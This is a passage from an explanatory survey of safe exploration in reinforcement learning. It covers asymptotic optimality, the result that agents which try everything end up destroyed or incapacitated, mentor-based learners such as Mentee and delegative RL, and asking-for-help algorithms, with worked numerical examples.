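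Even this weaker goal requires a lot of exploration. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A learner that eventually stops trying long runs of "down" can't rule out that one more run would lead to a reward of 1 forever. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, given a computable discount function. Leike notes that the result applies only to policies that don't randomize. A learner that randomizes could, for example, start an exploratory run with probability 1/t in round t. This probability tends to zero, but the expected number of runs grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million rounds.

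Leike also shows that asymptotic optimality, in the sense that the expected gap tends to zero, leads to sublinear regret if the environment is *recoverable* and the discounting is suitable. An environment is recoverable if a learner can act as badly as possible until round t, then switch to the best policy, and expect almost the same future value as if it had followed the best policy all along. The difference must tend to zero as t grows.

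Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose that recovering from a mistake takes 50 rounds without reward, after which the learner earns 1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake reduces future value by about 39 percent whenever it happens, so the environment is not recoverable. If round t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the learner looks further ahead as time passes, and the same mistake reduces future value by 22 percent at round 10,000 and 2.5 percent at round 1,000,000. No discounting of this kind helps in the two-door example, because choosing the wrong door always loses all future value.

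### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal is dangerous in itself. Their theorem applies to a learner that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and it assumes that the value of the learner's future in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1 (the *No Heaven* assumption). Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event, including the learner's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

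Suppose that a rover keeps coming back to the edge of a cliff. The proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that the rover drives forward at the edge only three times in its whole life.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical until the rover drives forward a fourth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment too, so the rover has to be asymptotically optimal in it.
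3. The rover never drives forward a fourth time, so it sees the same data in both environments. In the second one, driving forward at the edge would have a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of what the rover actually does stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The gap doesn't tend to zero, which is a contradiction.
4. The same argument rules out any other finite number, so the rover drives forward infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this to any computable behaviour of fixed length, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.
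5. If each drive destroys the rover with probability at least ε, the rover survives n drives with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.7 percent after 500 drives, and it tends to zero.

A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal learners, but only for dangers that are available in a lasting fraction of rounds.

The No Heaven assumption seems mild, since few real systems could receive almost the maximum reward forever. The two-door problem violates it because the good door gives a reward of 1 in every round, so a learner behind it has nothing to gain by exploring. If the reward were 0.9, the assumption would hold, and the learner would have to keep trying everything it could do in that room. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal learners they know of try everything even when the assumption fails.

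Requiring optimality in *every* computable environment, however implausible, is more questionable. An asymptotically optimal rover has to check whether a fourth drive off a cliff leads to endless reward, even though nobody expects it to. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and because he sensibly never tried it, he could never be sure.

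A Bayesian learner, which weighs environments by how probable they are, can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives nothing at first but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. If the learner tries the uncertain action in round 100 and gets nothing, trying it again is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The learner therefore never tries it again, which avoids most of the danger but means it is not asymptotically optimal. However, its behaviour depends on the probabilities it starts with, and Leike shows that a badly chosen set can stop the learner from taking even one exploratory action.

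An event stays accessible if there is a situation that recurs forever and in which a fixed behaviour, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call a learner *incapacitated* when its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an advanced machine with no way to destroy itself must have lost a great deal of ability.

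That doesn't always follow. Suppose the rover moves a metre farther from the only cliff each day. It could drive back on any day, but no fixed number of steps would always be enough to reach the cliff. Its destruction is therefore inaccessible, although the rover works as well as ever. The same is true if engineers fence off the cliff. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, where parents try to arrange things so that a child might break an arm but not a neck.

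The theorem also doesn't establish when the learner would be destroyed. If the rover drove off the cliff with probability 1/t on day t, and each drive had a 1 percent chance of destroying it, it would survive a million days with probability 87 percent. But a real environment contains many dangers, and the learner would have to try all of them.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' learner, Mentee, never explores by itself. In each round it either takes the action it currently believes is best or hands control to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. The more it expects to learn by watching, the more likely it is to hand over control.

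Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the environment and the mentor's policy, which limits how much it can learn in total. If it starts with 20 bits of uncertainty, for example, it can expect at most 200 lessons of 0.1 bits each. The probability that it asks the mentor therefore tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee's policy is also at least as valuable as the mentor's.

The theorem holds even if the mentor is bad, provided that the mentor's policy is among the possibilities Mentee considers and that Mentee's planning horizon doesn't keep growing. But exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and Mentee can still destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it compares Mentee's policy with the mentor's from Mentee's current position. If Mentee makes an irreversible mistake, the mentor could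 do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds.

In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap with a penalty of 30 per round forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three learners that explored without help until they fell into traps. Mentee queried the mentor in 6.7 percent of rounds. The test favours Mentee, since few real mentors know where every trap is.

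### Learning from an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* measures the agent against a stricter benchmark, the best policy followed from the start, and therefore requires a better mentor, called an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

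The learner starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, it draws one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the policy that would be best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, the action might lead into a trap, so the learner lets the advisor choose instead.

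In the two-door problem, the advisor would open only the left door under one hypothesis and only the right door under the other. The learner can't rule out that either door is a trap, so it delegates once and the advisor opens the good door.

Cohen and colleagues say this learner takes an action in a state only after seeing the advisor take it there. The algorithm in the paper is less restrictive, because it can take an action in a state where it has never watched the advisor, provided that every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action there. The learner can also do much better than an advisor who takes the best action only one time in ten, because it uses the rest of its data to work out which safe action is best.

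The learner discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most ηN, where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is 1 percent. A learner that makes this error could enter a trap. For longer runs, Kosoy lowers η, so the learner needs stronger evidence before it rules out a possible danger.

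With discount factor γ, the average loss per round is on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the learner looks about 10,000 rounds ahead (1 − γ = 0.0001), these expressions equal 0.1 and 10. If it looks 100 million rounds ahead, they equal 0.01 and 100.

These figures leave out some large factors. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and a value of 9 for Kosoy's measure of the loss from recoverable mistakes, the loss bound falls to 0.1 only when the learner looks about 3.5 trillion rounds ahead, even ignoring the bound's unknown constant. The analysis also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the user must choose the discount factor before the run begins.

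The proof in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, leaves out states that the learner can't reach from its starting state. Michael Cohen questioned how much such results cover, commenting that this could leave just one state. The objection seems weak, because any trap the learner could fall into is reachable and therefore stays in the problem.

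### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A learner that never sees the same state twice has to judge when an earlier answer still applies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem first for safety alone. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes that probability. The goal is to avoid catastrophe over all T rounds with nearly the same probability as the mentor.

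The learner can generalize because of an assumption similar to SafeOpt's limit on steepness. If the learner takes the mentor's action from one input and uses it at another input a distance d away, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L · d from what it would be with the mentor's own choice at the second input.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, the inputs between 0 and 1 might fall into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct action. If L = 1, a wrong action then has at most a 0.005 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and half that on average.

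Suppose the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each mistake is minor, but together they reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout to about 0.001 percent.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor always treats patients whose reading is above some threshold. If the mentor treats at 0.6 but not at 0.2, the learner knows what the mentor would do at every reading outside that range. In the earlier construction, the learner can't use an answer in one section to infer anything about another. The theorem measures simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. The VC dimension must be finite,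 and the inputs must be random enough that they don't concentrate on a few values. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm favours policies that have agreed with the mentor's past answers. It also asks for help when an input is unfamiliar, and records that input with the action the mentor chose. An input counts as unfamiliar if it is far from every recorded input where the mentor chose the action the algorithm now plans to take. The algorithm therefore makes few mistakes, and each one adds little risk. For inputs described by a single number, the added chance of catastrophe over T rounds is on the order of T^(−1/3), and the number of questions is on the order of T^(5/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would mean an added chance of 1 percent and 100,000 questions.

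*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets each action affect the next state. The learner and the mentor start from the same state and then follow their own paths, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's. So if the mentor opens the good door and the learner opens the bad one, the learner's regret grows in every later round.

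Their proof treats any harmful departure from the mentor's path as a catastrophe. Such a departure can cost at most T in reward. If its total probability is on the order of T^(−1/4), the expected loss is therefore on the order of T^(3/4), which is sublinear. With states described by n numbers, both regret and the number of questions are on the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithms and other factors. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 when n = 1 but about 530,000 when n = 10, so the learner would ask in more than half of all rounds. Bringing the rate down to 1 percent would take 100 million rounds in the first case and 10⁴⁴ in the second.

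The algorithm also needs to know the class of policies that contains the mentor's, and to measure exactly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare the second requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

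### What each benchmark allows

The guarantees differ most in what they allow at the two doors:

| Guarantee | What the mentor must be like | Benchmark | At the two doors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymptotic optimality | no mentor | best policy from the learner's current position | either door is acceptable |
| Mentee | policy among those considered | mentor's policy from the learner's current position | either door is acceptable |
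| Delegative learning | never enters traps, sometimes acts optimally | best policy from the start | the learner must almost always open the good door |
| Asking for help, safety only | policy in a known, learnable class | mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the same inputs | the learner must be nearly as safe as the mentor |
| Asking for help, with rewards | policy in a known, learnable class | mentor's total reward from the same start | the learner must do nearly as well as the mentor |

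Only delegative learning guarantees a result close to the true optimum, and it assumes an advisor who never enters a trap. The two methods that ask for help in unfamiliar situations allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but their guarantees are then weaker, because a learner that copies the mentor's mistakes counts as having no regret.

### Safe eventually or safe by a deadline

Contributors to the Alignment Forum have also debated whether a safety guarantee that holds only in the limit is good enough. One argument for accepting such a guarantee is that no physical machine can be certain to stay safe for its whole life. If a machine learns what people value from its observations, some sequence of observations would lead it to a terrible conclusion, and there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays will change its memory to contain that sequence. Over a long enough time, such errors should make up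 only a small share of the machine's data, so a guarantee about the limit could still hold.

This argument rules out safety with probability 1, but not a bound on the probability of failure by a given time. SafeOpt's δ is such a bound, and Kosoy's result bounds the expected loss for a given discount factor. These guarantees are more useful than asymptotic ones where mistakes are permanent, because a learner that would eventually become safe can be destroyed before it does.

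Finite-time guarantees need stronger assumptions about the environment, such as a finite number of states. One proposal for relaxing them is to assume that the learner can always get from the advisor's path back to the best one in a reasonable time. Critics reply that this is usually impossible in the real world. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee for computable environments in general that was stronger than Mentee's and didn't lead to destruction or incapacitation.
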